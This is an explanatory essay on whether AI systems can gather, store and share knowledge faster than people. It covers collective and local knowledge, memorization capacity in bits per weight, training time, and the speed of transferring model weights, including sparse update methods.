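Collins has often used language as an example of collective knowledge. No individual decides what counts as good English, and people become fluent mostly by living among other speakers. Chatbots now write fluent English although nobody gave them a complete set of rules.

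In his 2024 article, Collins accepts that neural networks are a real change. Earlier programmers tried to extract rules from experts and write them into programs, which soon went out of date. Neural networks can find new patterns on their own, and he says they come much closer to human socialisation, the process by which people absorb the ways of a group. He now objects mainly to where language models get their information.

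Children first learn to speak in a small group, usually a family, whose members mostly agree on what things are called and what is true. Language models instead start with a huge amount of writing by people who disagree, including some who are lying. Collins says people often confuse what is on the internet with "the sum total of human knowledge". *More problems of large language models*, a follow-up paper, sorts the failures of these models into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to the models' sources of information.

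If he is right, a machine could read everything ever published and still lack much of what people know. Collins and Thorne give an example from the physics of gravitational waves. Collins sent some specialists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the usual method of detecting the waves. One said it was professionally done and that its author knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all decided to ignore it. Some had never heard of the author or the journal, and some recognized the style of a familiar kind of crank. According to Collins and Thorne, specialists learn to make such judgements largely by talking to one another, in conversations that language models have no access to.

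They also tested language models with a changed version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. The contestant chooses box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch to box B, which raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse.

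All 20 models tested in April 2025 advised switching, and none mentioned the possibility that survivors might prefer a goat. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted raised it. Collins and Thorne left out four other human replies, two of which gave no reasons, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well people did. The models are also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

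Collins and Thorne expected later models to solve the goat puzzle once people had written about it. They attribute much of the models' apparent progress to people putting more of their understanding into writing. By their reasoning, a model solving it today wouldn't be evidence against their view, but a model solving a series of puzzles that nobody had discussed would be.

Collins's own career suggests how a machine might get further. He spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists without becoming one. Twice he took tests in which he answered questions as if he were a physicist in the field, and he says he passed quite convincingly. He argues that people who spend long enough in a group's conversations can learn to talk, and judge, much as its members do, even if they never do the practical work. He therefore disagrees with Dreyfus, because his argument implies that a machine could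 acquire a lot of human understanding without a human body.

A language model that could listen to the physicists might therefore learn as Collins did. He and Thorne agree that "the potential is there", but they think it would be dangerous to let models learn from uncontrolled speech, because nobody would select the speakers as scientists do when they decide whom to admit to their discussions. They also think the model would need a structured education, with general training in physics before it joined the specialists.

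These practical obstacles are serious, but they differ from the barrier Collins described in 2010, when he thought people would have to explain how societies work before machines could acquire collective knowledge. If a model can absorb that knowledge by listening, nobody needs to explain it first, and the owner could copy the resulting weights like any others. The copies would still go out of date as the physicists changed their minds, so the model would have to keep listening.

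## The case that gathering knowledge is the slow step

A third group of writers thinks that easy copying matters less than it seems, because new knowledge is slow to gather. A model that learned from physicists' conversations could learn of a discovery only after the physicists had made it. Even if the model could be copied in minutes, the next measurement might take years.

### Why nobody could collect all human knowledge

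In the 1940s, economists debated whether a central planning board could run an economy as well as a market does. Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the board would never have the knowledge it needed. He allowed that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but said people also rely on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows which houses are for sale this week, and a foreman knows which machine is idle.

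Unlike Polanyi's cyclist, who can't put his knowledge into words, Hayek's shipper could easily say what he knows. His knowledge stays out of books because it concerns one ship on one day, and it is worthless once the ship has sailed.

In Hayek's description, human knowledge is spread over millions of people, often contradictory, and changing every day, so a machine couldn't read through it once as it could a library. Some of it doesn't exist until people act. A price, for example, results from what buyers and sellers do, so a machine that had copied everything anyone knew in the morning would still not have the price they arrive at by noon.

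Hayek also showed how little information people may need to share. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers worldwide use less of it, though hardly any of them know about the mine. They would do the same if the price rose because someone had found a new use for tin. A price takes only a few dozen bits and is enough to make thousands of strangers change their plans, whereas Hinton measures the advantage of digital machines by the trillion bits they could exchange.

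Part of Hayek's argument is out of date. He said that this kind of knowledge can't be captured in statistics, because statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in quality and location. A modern shipping company can track every container separately, and a program could check the free space on every ship each minute. But someone must still install the tracker, and a shipper who profits from knowing about an empty hold has a reason to keep quiet about it. Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". His argument would allow a machine to take that man's place, because he objects to gathering everything in one mind.

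### Why driving took longer than chess

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the modern version of the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AlphaZero's few hours of practice with the development of self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, and the better data from those drives improved the software. But this took more than two decades, because a car's mistakes can kill people, so engineers could expand each round of driving only a little beyond the last.

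Existing data can also be misleading. Epic, an American medical records company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The tool had partly learned to recognize cases that doctors had already caught, so sending it to more hospitals faster would only have spread the error.

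Narayanan and Kapoor expect many organizations to need their own learning loop, because much of what their staff know is unwritten and privacy rules limit what they can send to an AI company. New scientific and social knowledge may take even longer to gather. Testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

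They compare this to electricity. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos were common but had done little for productivity. Factory owners gained much only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganized the work. Learning how to do this took experiments across many industries.

Software reaches its users much faster than dynamos did, but Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having it from using it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

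Some of these delays come from habits and regulations, which slow the use of things people already know. These delays matter for the economy, the essay's main subject, but they are weak evidence about what machines can learn. Driving and sepsis are better evidence, although driving also supports Hinton, because every new car can have the finished software on the day it is built.

### Knowledge that needs no experiment

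AlphaZero could learn chess in hours because the rules determine who has won. Mathematics has the same advantage, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on events in the outside world. A machine that can find proofs could therefore produce new knowledge about as fast as its chips allow.

In October 2026, OpenAI provided a large test case by publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced mostly by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of its chatbot that spends longer on hard questions. If every manuscript counts as one result, the total is about 2,170 hours. One copy would need three months for that, but 722 copies working in parallel could do it in an afternoon. This total leaves out the failures, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel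 mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, while the manuscripts cover only 372 groups of related results.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

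About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, worries mainly about the rest. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

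Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but a person still has to check that the statement is the one they meant. If a mathematician wants to prove something about all whole numbers but types it for even numbers only, Lean will accept a correct proof of the narrower claim.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a different mismatch there, between the Lean code and the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

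People are taking longer to understand the model's results than the model took to produce them. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's proofs directly affected his own research. He said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet, according to *FT* (2026), Vedomosti's Russian summary of a Financial Times article. OpenAI has also announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

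The manuscripts are good evidence that machines can create knowledge without experiments, even if some of the proofs turn out to be wrong. A correct Lean proof is about the easiest kind of knowledge to share, because anyone who receives the file can check it by computer without trusting the sender. In this part of mathematics, finding proofs is no longer the only slow step, because people now also have to work out whether the unchecked proofs are right and what the checked ones mean.

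The same reply works for games and for programs with reliable tests, where a computer can tell whether an attempt has succeeded. A simulation of the physical world is less dependable, because it contains only what its makers thought to include. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes driverless Waymo taxis that gathered in a parking lot at night and honked at one another, annoying people in the apartments next door. A simulator could have revealed this only if someone had thought of filling a parking lot with idle taxis. A simulated patient can't reveal a side effect that depends on biology nobody has discovered.

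### Why each copy has little of its own to share

Patel's imagined company staffed by AIs depends on copies that learn from their work. A few months after describing it, Patel (2025) explained why current models couldn't do this. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated their work five out of ten. His main complaint was that they didn't improve with practice the way his human editors had.

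He did see some learning within a session. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote several paragraphs it began to suggest good ones. His corrections were only in the model's context, though, so it lost everything it had learned about his taste when the session ended.

Patel compares this with teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. If each student got only one attempt, and the teacher then wrote down what went wrong for the next student to read, nobody would learn to play, however good the written instructions became. Some programs summarize a session to preserve what was learned, but Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

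If he is right, a million copies of such a model can work all day without their weights changing. Their owner can collect records of what happened, but the copies have no new skills to pool. AI companies try to make up for this by teaching models skills before release. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of firms that create practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

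Patel thinks the consequences would be enormous if models did learn on the job. Copies could pool what they learned in different jobs, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. It might become superintelligent quite quickly without any further improvement in its algorithms. He gave even odds that by 2032 models would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does.

In December 2025, Patel said he expected this to happen gradually. He thought AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, meaning learning that continues after release, but that matching people at it could take another five to ten years. He therefore doubted that the first company to make progress would get far ahead of the others. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him that the lack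 of this ability was a major obstacle, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more hopeful.

### Many copies learning at once

Some replies to Patel's June essay suggested that models might learn from their work in a cruder way. One commenter, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, expected companies to fine-tune their models on new data every week and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real jobs. He saw a 50% chance of flexible learning of this kind by the end of 2028. Under a weekly schedule, a lesson that one copy learned on Monday might reach the others the following week, which is far from instant but much faster than training a new employee.

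The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something and training strengthens whatever worked, could resemble the way people learn at work. In his view, models learn less well than people this way mainly because they are bad at judging their own success and learn less from each attempt. But a company could make up for this by giving a model a lot of experience, since it has to teach a skill only once before copying it everywhere.

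Suppose a person needs 100 attempts to learn a task and a model needs 100,000. If 10,000 copies of the model are doing the task, each needs only ten attempts. The copies could finish first even though the model learns a thousandth as much from each attempt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a related point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, writing that once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, "that's it, it's done."

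This reply holds best for tasks that are similar everywhere and whose results can be checked quickly, such as processing standard invoices. The company also needs permission to use the data and a way to combine the lessons without damaging what the model has already learned. Patel's transcripts might qualify, and Greenblatt thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle them.

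The reply is weaker for Hayek's kind of knowledge. Copies of an AI in every port could find out which ships had room, but they would have to keep asking, and a copy in Rotterdam would gain little from knowing that a ship in Lagos had an empty hold yesterday.

Extra copies also can't shorten a wait. If a drug causes harm only after patients have taken it for five years, a trial with a million patients will measure the harm more precisely than a trial with a thousand, but it will still take five years.

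## How much a model can store and how long it takes to learn

People have already written down much of what they know, so a company could train a model on it without waiting for new experiments. The company would still need a model with enough weights to hold the knowledge, and enough time to train it.

### Bits per weight

Researchers measure how much a model has stored in units called bits. One bit can distinguish between two equally likely possibilities, and ten bits can distinguish among 1,024. Real knowledge is hard to measure this way because nobody knows exactly how many bits a library contains or how often each fact appeared in a model's training data. Experimenters therefore make up data with a number of bits they can calculate.

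Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented millions of people. For each one, a program picked a name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random and wrote a short biography in English. Leaving out the name, each person comes to about 48 bits. The birth date accounts for 16 of these, since there are 67,200 possible dates. A model that is certain of the right date has stored all 16 bits. If it gives the right date a probability of one half, it has stored 15, and if it can only guess at random, it has stored none. Adding this up over all the facts gives the model's capacity:

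bits per weight = (bits in the facts − bits the model is still unsure of) ÷ number of weights

Models with 1 million to 500 million weights stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures to each fact, they stored about 1 bit per weight. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, a model with 100 exposures stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Putting a label in front of the useful passages, much as a web address identifies a page as Wikipedia's, raised this to about half.

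Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences instead of facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens, the pieces into which a language model divides text. Each token was chosen at random from 2,048 options, so it held 11 bits of information and a full sequence held 704. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict one only by memorizing it. As the models received more data, their storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

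The two figures differ at least partly because the experiments count different things. The models that learned biographies also had to learn some English, which takes up weights but isn't counted in the formula, whereas every token in the random sequences is counted. The second experiment also repeated the smaller datasets far more often, with a set of 16,000 sequences shown about 128,000 times. Other details of the setup matter too, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight, also on random data.

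A model also uses weights for skills such as writing a good paragraph or following an argument, which none of these experiments measured. With real text, Morris and colleagues found that once a model is full, it memorizes less of each passage and learns more of the patterns that passages share. They mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about one bit for every 500 tokens, so it can't have kept most of that text word for word.

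*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to show that models can store much more. The researchers searched for the smallest transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that could perfectly memorize a set of random facts. Ten times as many facts required only a slightly wider network. For 49,920 facts, the network's layers needed just 4,617 weights.

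But the model also needs a table with a row of weights for every person or place it can name. In that case the table had about 316,000 weights, 99% of the total. Counting every weight, the model stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight on the larger datasets, close to the earlier figure for biographies. Training ran for up to 40,000 exposures, so the limit of about 2 bits doesn't seem to come from stopping too soon. It is uncertain whether the pattern holds for models millions of times larger.

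### What current models know

Companies rarely publish the number of weights in their strongest models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tries to estimate it by testing how many obscure facts each model has stored. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, such as when a little-known museum was founded. Reasoning doesn't help much, because a model can't deduce a founding year it hasn't stored.

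Among 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in weights added about 16 percentage points to the score. In a comparison of 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models did hardly any better than older ones of the same size. Reasoning has improved in newer models, though. Li cites an estimate that the number of weights needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. Better training methods have apparently taught small models to reason without enabling them to store many more facts.

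OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 83%, which would correspond to 4.7 trillion weights, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Models that often decline to answer look smaller than they are, which is why Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came out at only 236 billion. At the hardest level, the best models answered only 22% to 28% of the questions correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

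Li also cites an estimate of what it would take to memorize Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts such as "SpaceX, chief executive, Elon Musk". Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, calculated that a model would need about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. They drew a straight line through results from models with at most half a billion weights and extended it more than a thousandfold. Their small models kept storing more facts until about 1,000 passes, so a model with fewer than a trillion weights might be enough if it trained for longer.

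A model that Lu and colleagues trained on facts about companies wasted some of its space by memorizing "this company's representative is Zhang" and "Zhang represents this company" as if they were unrelated. Basareh and colleagues saw similar waste when they adjusted only two training settings. After they adjusted more, a model could memorize two-way facts, such as who is whose sibling, with fewer weights than the same number of unrelated facts. Better training may therefore save some space, at least where facts repeat each other.

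### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

A model may fail to answer a question even though the answer is in its weights. For example, the rock band Oasis played its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. A model may correctly answer where Oasis first played, but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and had it supply the rest. To test whether it could use the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction, and the model had to get all four right most of the time.

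The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Letting the models write out intermediate steps first reduced this to 11% to 12%, but that takes extra computing, even for a question as simple as where a band first played.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, but could immediately recall 63% of those it had stored. For the most-visited fifth, it had stored 99.5% and could immediately recall 85% of those. The models also did worse on reversed questions, mostly when they had to produce the answer themselves. In multiple-choice tests, they usually recognized the answer to a reversed question at least as easily as the answer to the original.

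Calderon and colleagues conclude that a model's recall of a fact depends on how the fact appeared in its training data. In an extreme case from Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work, models trained on only one version of each person's biography could memorize it word for word but could then answer almost no questions about it. Models trained on many wordings of the same facts could answer such questions. A company may therefore need to rewrite its training texts many times to make a model's knowledge usable, which adds to the training.

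The test covers only Wikipedia, and more recent models may recall more. It also complicates Li's results, because a model that fails to answer an obscure question may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it. His scores are therefore better evidence of what people can get out of a model than of what it stores.

### How much there is to learn

At 2 bits of knowledge per weight, a model with a trillion weights can hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. The model's file is larger, taking up a terabyte if each weight is stored in 8 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding weights to 8 bits lost almost no capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.

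They estimate that even a model with 7 billion weights could hold the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks. They count 4.5 billion words in Wikipedia and allow 16 billion for textbooks. They believe all this contains fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than one bit per word, but they didn't measure it. Wikidata's 15 billion facts would exceed that total even at one bit each. They also count knowledge as separate facts, such as a date or a capital city, which suits an encyclopedia better than a novel.

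Estimates of the stock of text count every word, so a fact that appears in thousands of places is counted thousands of times. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites an estimate of about 400 trillion tokens of high-quality human-written text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, expected training sets to reach the size of the whole public stock between 2026 and 2032. If a token has about four letters and each letter carries about one bit, storing those 400 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 quadrillion bits. The world's computers hold far more data, but so much of it is video, backups and duplicates that its size is a poor guide to how much people know.

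People store much less than that. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult retains about a billion bits from experience. He based this partly on how quickly people take information into long-term memory and lose it. Another method is to count the brain's connections, between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion, and assume a few bits for each. That gives a far higher figure, but *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* points out that nobody knows how many of those connections contribute to memory, which is a good reason to prefer Landauer's method.

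| What the estimate counts | Bits | Space needed, in trillion-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| What one adult remembers, according to Landauer | 1 billion | 0.05% of one model |
| Facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks, according to Allen-Zhu and Li | under 14 billion | under 0.7% of one model |
| Every word of the 400 trillion tokens | 1.6 quadrillion | 800 models |
| The memories of 8 billion people, if none overlapped | 8 quintillion | 4 million models |

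The figure in the last row is much too high, because people remember many of the same things. Models also can't learn most of those memories yet, since nobody has recorded them. One large model could easily hold the facts in the main reference works, but not every word that people have published.

A model may not have to memorize all of this text. The 400 trillion tokens would fit on about 80 large hard drives as ordinary files, which a model could search when it needed something. Lu and colleagues recommend this kind of lookup for facts. The model would have access to far more than it had learned, though it would have to find and read the right passage each time.

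### How long the training takes

Engineers estimate the work of training with a simple rule:

number of operations = 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a total, which is two operations per weight. Backpropagation takes about four more.

Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens. Under the rule, training requires 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. Each chip in a cluster of 100,000 might be capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips use 40% of that capacity for useful work, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and training takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

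The company could shorten this by using only some of the weights for each token, as many large models do. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests of small models that used 8.8% of their weights at a time, ordinary models stored only about 1.3 times as much. Li's results for full-sized models also suggest that factual knowledge depends more on the total number of weights than on the number in use. Using 8.8% of the weights at a time would cut the 35 days to about three, if the chips worked just as efficiently.

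However, 35 days of training would not necessarily fill the model. Each invented biography contains about 48 bits of facts in roughly 70 tokens. Filling a trillion weights at 2 bits each would take about 42 billion biographies, and the model would have to train on each one 1,000 times. Training on those nearly 3 quadrillion tokens would take the same cluster 14 years. If the model saw each biography only 100 times, it would store half as much, and training would take about eight months.

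Large models may need far less repetition than this. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), two models with 70 billion weights memorized 47% and 67% of a set of documents after six passes, while models with 1 to 13 billion weights memorized less than 1%. The documents were Wikipedia pages that were probably already in the models' earlier training data, so the test somewhat overstates how easily models learn. Memorizing a page also doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about it.

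When Lu and colleagues trained a model on one set of facts and then on another, the second set overwrote much of the first. A company that wants to add this week's news to a model's weights may therefore have to train on older material again so the model doesn't lose it. Putting a news report into the model's context instead takes only seconds.

Machines can't learn everything instantly, even from text that somebody has already collected. Finishing the 35-day example in one second would take about 300 billion chips even if the work could be divided perfectly among them, and it can't be, because each update to the weights has to wait for the one before. Training is still much faster than a person could read the text. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 100,000 years to get through the same 20 trillion tokens. The company has to train the model only once,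 and after that, how soon other machines can have the result depends on how fast it can send the file.

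## How fast a model's knowledge can cross the planet

The time a file takes to reach a single receiver is:

transfer time = latency + (bits in the file ÷ bandwidth)

A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. A link carrying 100 gigabits per second would deliver it in 160 seconds. At 5 gigabits per second it would take about 53 minutes, and at 1 gigabit per second about 4.4 hours. These are minimum times, because they assume nothing else is using the link.

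More bandwidth can't make sharing instant, because it doesn't reduce latency, the time the first bit takes to arrive. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so it needs about a tenth of a second to cover the roughly 20,000 kilometres halfway round the Earth. In practice the first bit takes longer, because cables don't follow the shortest route.

For a short message, a tenth of a second is close enough to instant. In Harari's example, the announcement of a new medicine might be a few thousand bits long, and AI doctors on every continent could have it in a split second, as he wrote. If they needed a newly trained model instead, they would wait minutes or hours.

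### Reaching many machines

Suppose one data centre has to send the trillion-weight model to 1,023 others. If it sends the copies one after another over a 100-gigabit link, the job takes about 45 hours. The job is much faster if every data centre that has the model passes it on. After 160 seconds two have it, after 320 seconds four have it, and after ten rounds, or about 27 minutes, all 1,024 have it. Another ten rounds would bring the number to about a million. Receivers can save more time by passing on each piece of the file as it arrives, so the whole group finishes not long after a single receiver would.

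*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. During training, ByteDance sends new weights to up to thousands of chips every few minutes to tens of minutes. A central server keeps only a list of which machines have which version. A machine that needs the new weights copies them directly from another machine and then becomes a source itself. When the machines are in different data centres, the system avoids repeatedly sending the same data over the slow link between them. This cut the time chips spent waiting by a factor of up to 19.

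Transfer speed can depend as much on the software as on the cable. In one measurement, moving 40 gigabytes between two machines took 32 seconds with a general-purpose storage system, but about 0.2 seconds when the data went directly from one machine's chip memory to the other's.

The chips had to wait because a machine can't use weights that are only partly updated. For example, the two-weight taxi network could switch from weights of 1 and 4 to 8 and 0.5 and still give the same fares. But if only the first new weight had arrived, its weights would be 8 and 4, and it would calculate a fare of 96 dollars for a 12-dollar ride.

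The fastest transfers happen inside a single cluster, where many chips can send at once. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports updating a model with a trillion weights in 1.3 seconds by having 256 training chips each send their share directly to 128 others. Even at 8 bits per weight, that is more than 6 trillion bits per second. The paper gives no transfer speed for machines on different continents.

### Sending only the weights that changed

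When a company updates a model often, it may not need to send the whole model each time. In reinforcement learning, some chips run the model to produce attempts at a task, while others use the results to adjust the weights. The first group needs the new weights after every update or every few updates, or its attempts will come from an outdated model.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the weights of a 30-billion-weight model before and after such updates. In each of the five varieties of reinforcement learning they tried, 99.3% to 99.4% of the 16-bit weights did not change. The trainer can therefore send a list of changes, and the receiver can overwrite only those weights.

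The list is more than a hundredth of the size of the file, because it must also give each changed weight's position. A new value takes 2 bytes and a position takes 4, so:

size reduction = 2 ÷ (6 × share of weights that changed)

If 0.62% of the weights change, a list of the changed weights is about 54 times smaller than the full file. Hu and colleagues shrink the list further by recording the distance from one changed weight to the next, which usually fits in 2 bytes, and by compressing the values. Each change then takes about 3.2 bytes, which makes the list about 100 times smaller than the full file. For models with 8 to 671 billion weights, they report that the compressed lists are 60 to 101 times smaller.

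| Link speed | Full trillion-weight model | Changes only, if they are 60 to 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 1.6 to 2.7 seconds |
| 5 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 32 to 53 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 2.7 to 4.4 minutes |

Sending only the changes to the weights loses no information. During a 500-step training run, Hu and colleagues rebuilt the weights from the list of changes and also sent them in full, and the two versions matched bit for bit every time.

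They also compare their update time with those of other systems for models of about a terabyte. They took the other systems' figures from public reports, so the tests used different hardware:

| System | What it sends | Reported update time |
|---|---|---|
| Slime/Miles | All weights | 740 seconds |
| Moonshot AI's Checkpoint Engine | All weights | Up to 20 seconds |
| AWex | All weights | Up to 10 seconds |
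| SparseRL-Sync | Changes only | About 1 second |

The drop from 740 seconds to 1 makes the method look more powerful than it is. The table leaves out *fabric-lib*, which needed only 1.3 seconds to send every weight. Hu and colleagues timed models with up to 106 billion weights, or about 212 gigabytes, and calculated the times for a model with 671 billion weights from those results.

Their tests on the same hardware are a better guide. Transferring only the changes was 11 to 14 times as fast on a very fast network and 20 to 27 times as fast on a slower one. On the slower network, the transfer for the 106-billion-weight model took 2.3 seconds instead of 46. Even that network could carry about 180 gigabits per second to each eight-chip machine, far more than an ordinary internet connection.

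In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) tested a similar method, PULSE, on the public internet. Their trainer sent changes through relay servers to machines around the world that were helping to train models with 7 billion weights. The full file would have been 14 gigabytes, but the average update was 108 megabytes, about 130 times smaller. Checks on every transfer confirmed that the receivers had exactly the right weights.

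Miahi and Belilovsky mention an earlier project that took an average of 14 minutes per round to send a 62-gigabyte model to machines in different places. At the same speed, an update 130 times smaller would arrive in about six and a half seconds.

### Why rounding leaves most weights unchanged

During reinforcement learning, the trainer keeps a more precise copy of the model, with 32 bits per weight. Hu and colleagues found that every update changed more than 99% of the weights in that copy, but most of the changes are so small that they disappear when the trainer rounds the weights to 16 bits.

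The usual 16-bit format, BF16, has only 128 steps between one power of two and the next. If the taxi network's weight is 4, the next larger number BF16 can represent is 4.03125. The 32-bit weight has to rise by about 0.0156, half that gap, before it rounds up to 4.03125. As a rough rule, a change appears in BF16 only if it is larger than the weight divided by 256.

In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, a typical update changed a weight by about 0.000003. At that rate, a weight of 4 would need about 5,200 updates in the same direction before its 16-bit version changed. Most weights in a language model are between 0.01 and 1, so they need fewer updates, though usually still many. The small changes add up in the 32-bit copy, and the trainer sends the new value once the 16-bit version changes.

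The amount of data to send therefore depends heavily on the number format. Hu and colleagues found that a typical update changed 2.4% of the weights in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, compared with 0.6% in BF16 and less than 0.1% in an 8-bit format.

The changes are also scattered. A model stores its weights in many separate tables, and only 5% to 6% of the tables were unchanged after an update. The trainer can't save time by sending only the tables for a particular subject, which fits the earlier point that a network doesn't keep each piece of knowledge in one place.

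### Where the saving runs out

A list of changes works only on a machine that already has the previous version. A newly built robot or a data centre running a different model needs the whole file. A machine that missed an update must get those changes before it can use the next list.

The list also grows with the time it covers. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of the weights were unchanged after eight updates, but they cite earlier research in which a full course of reinforcement learning changed 5% to 30% of a model's weights. At 6 bytes per change, the list is about seven times smaller than the full file when 5% of the weights have changed, and only slightly smaller when 30% have. Once more than a third have changed, sending the full file takes less data.

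Other kinds of training usually change more weights at a time. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers typically takes larger steps than reinforcement learning, so rounding erases fewer of the changes. If a model trains and runs entirely in 32-bit numbers, nearly every weight changes. The reduction in data was also smaller when Miahi and Belilovsky had four trainers learn separately for several steps and then pool their changes. For a 7-billion-weight model, each trainer had to send 1.77 gigabytes instead of 30.5, about 17 times less.

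Finding the changes also takes memory, because PULSE and several similar systems keep an older copy of the weights to compare with the new one. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a way to avoid keeping that copy.

Sending far less data may not speed up learning much. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) describes a method for models that learn through an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose other weights stay fixed. The method sends 2.3 megabytes per update instead of the full adapter's 139.5. At 125 megabits per second for each receiver, this shortened a round of training from about 24 seconds to 16. Producing answers and training on them took almost all of those 16 seconds, so a faster connection would have made little further difference.

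### A sentence against a trillion bits

Hinton compares the roughly 100 bits in a sentence with the billion or trillion bits that two digital copies could exchange. His figure for a sentence agrees well with measurements of speech. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that speakers of all 17 languages studied convey about 39 bits per second on average. At that rate, a 100-bit sentence takes about two and a half seconds.

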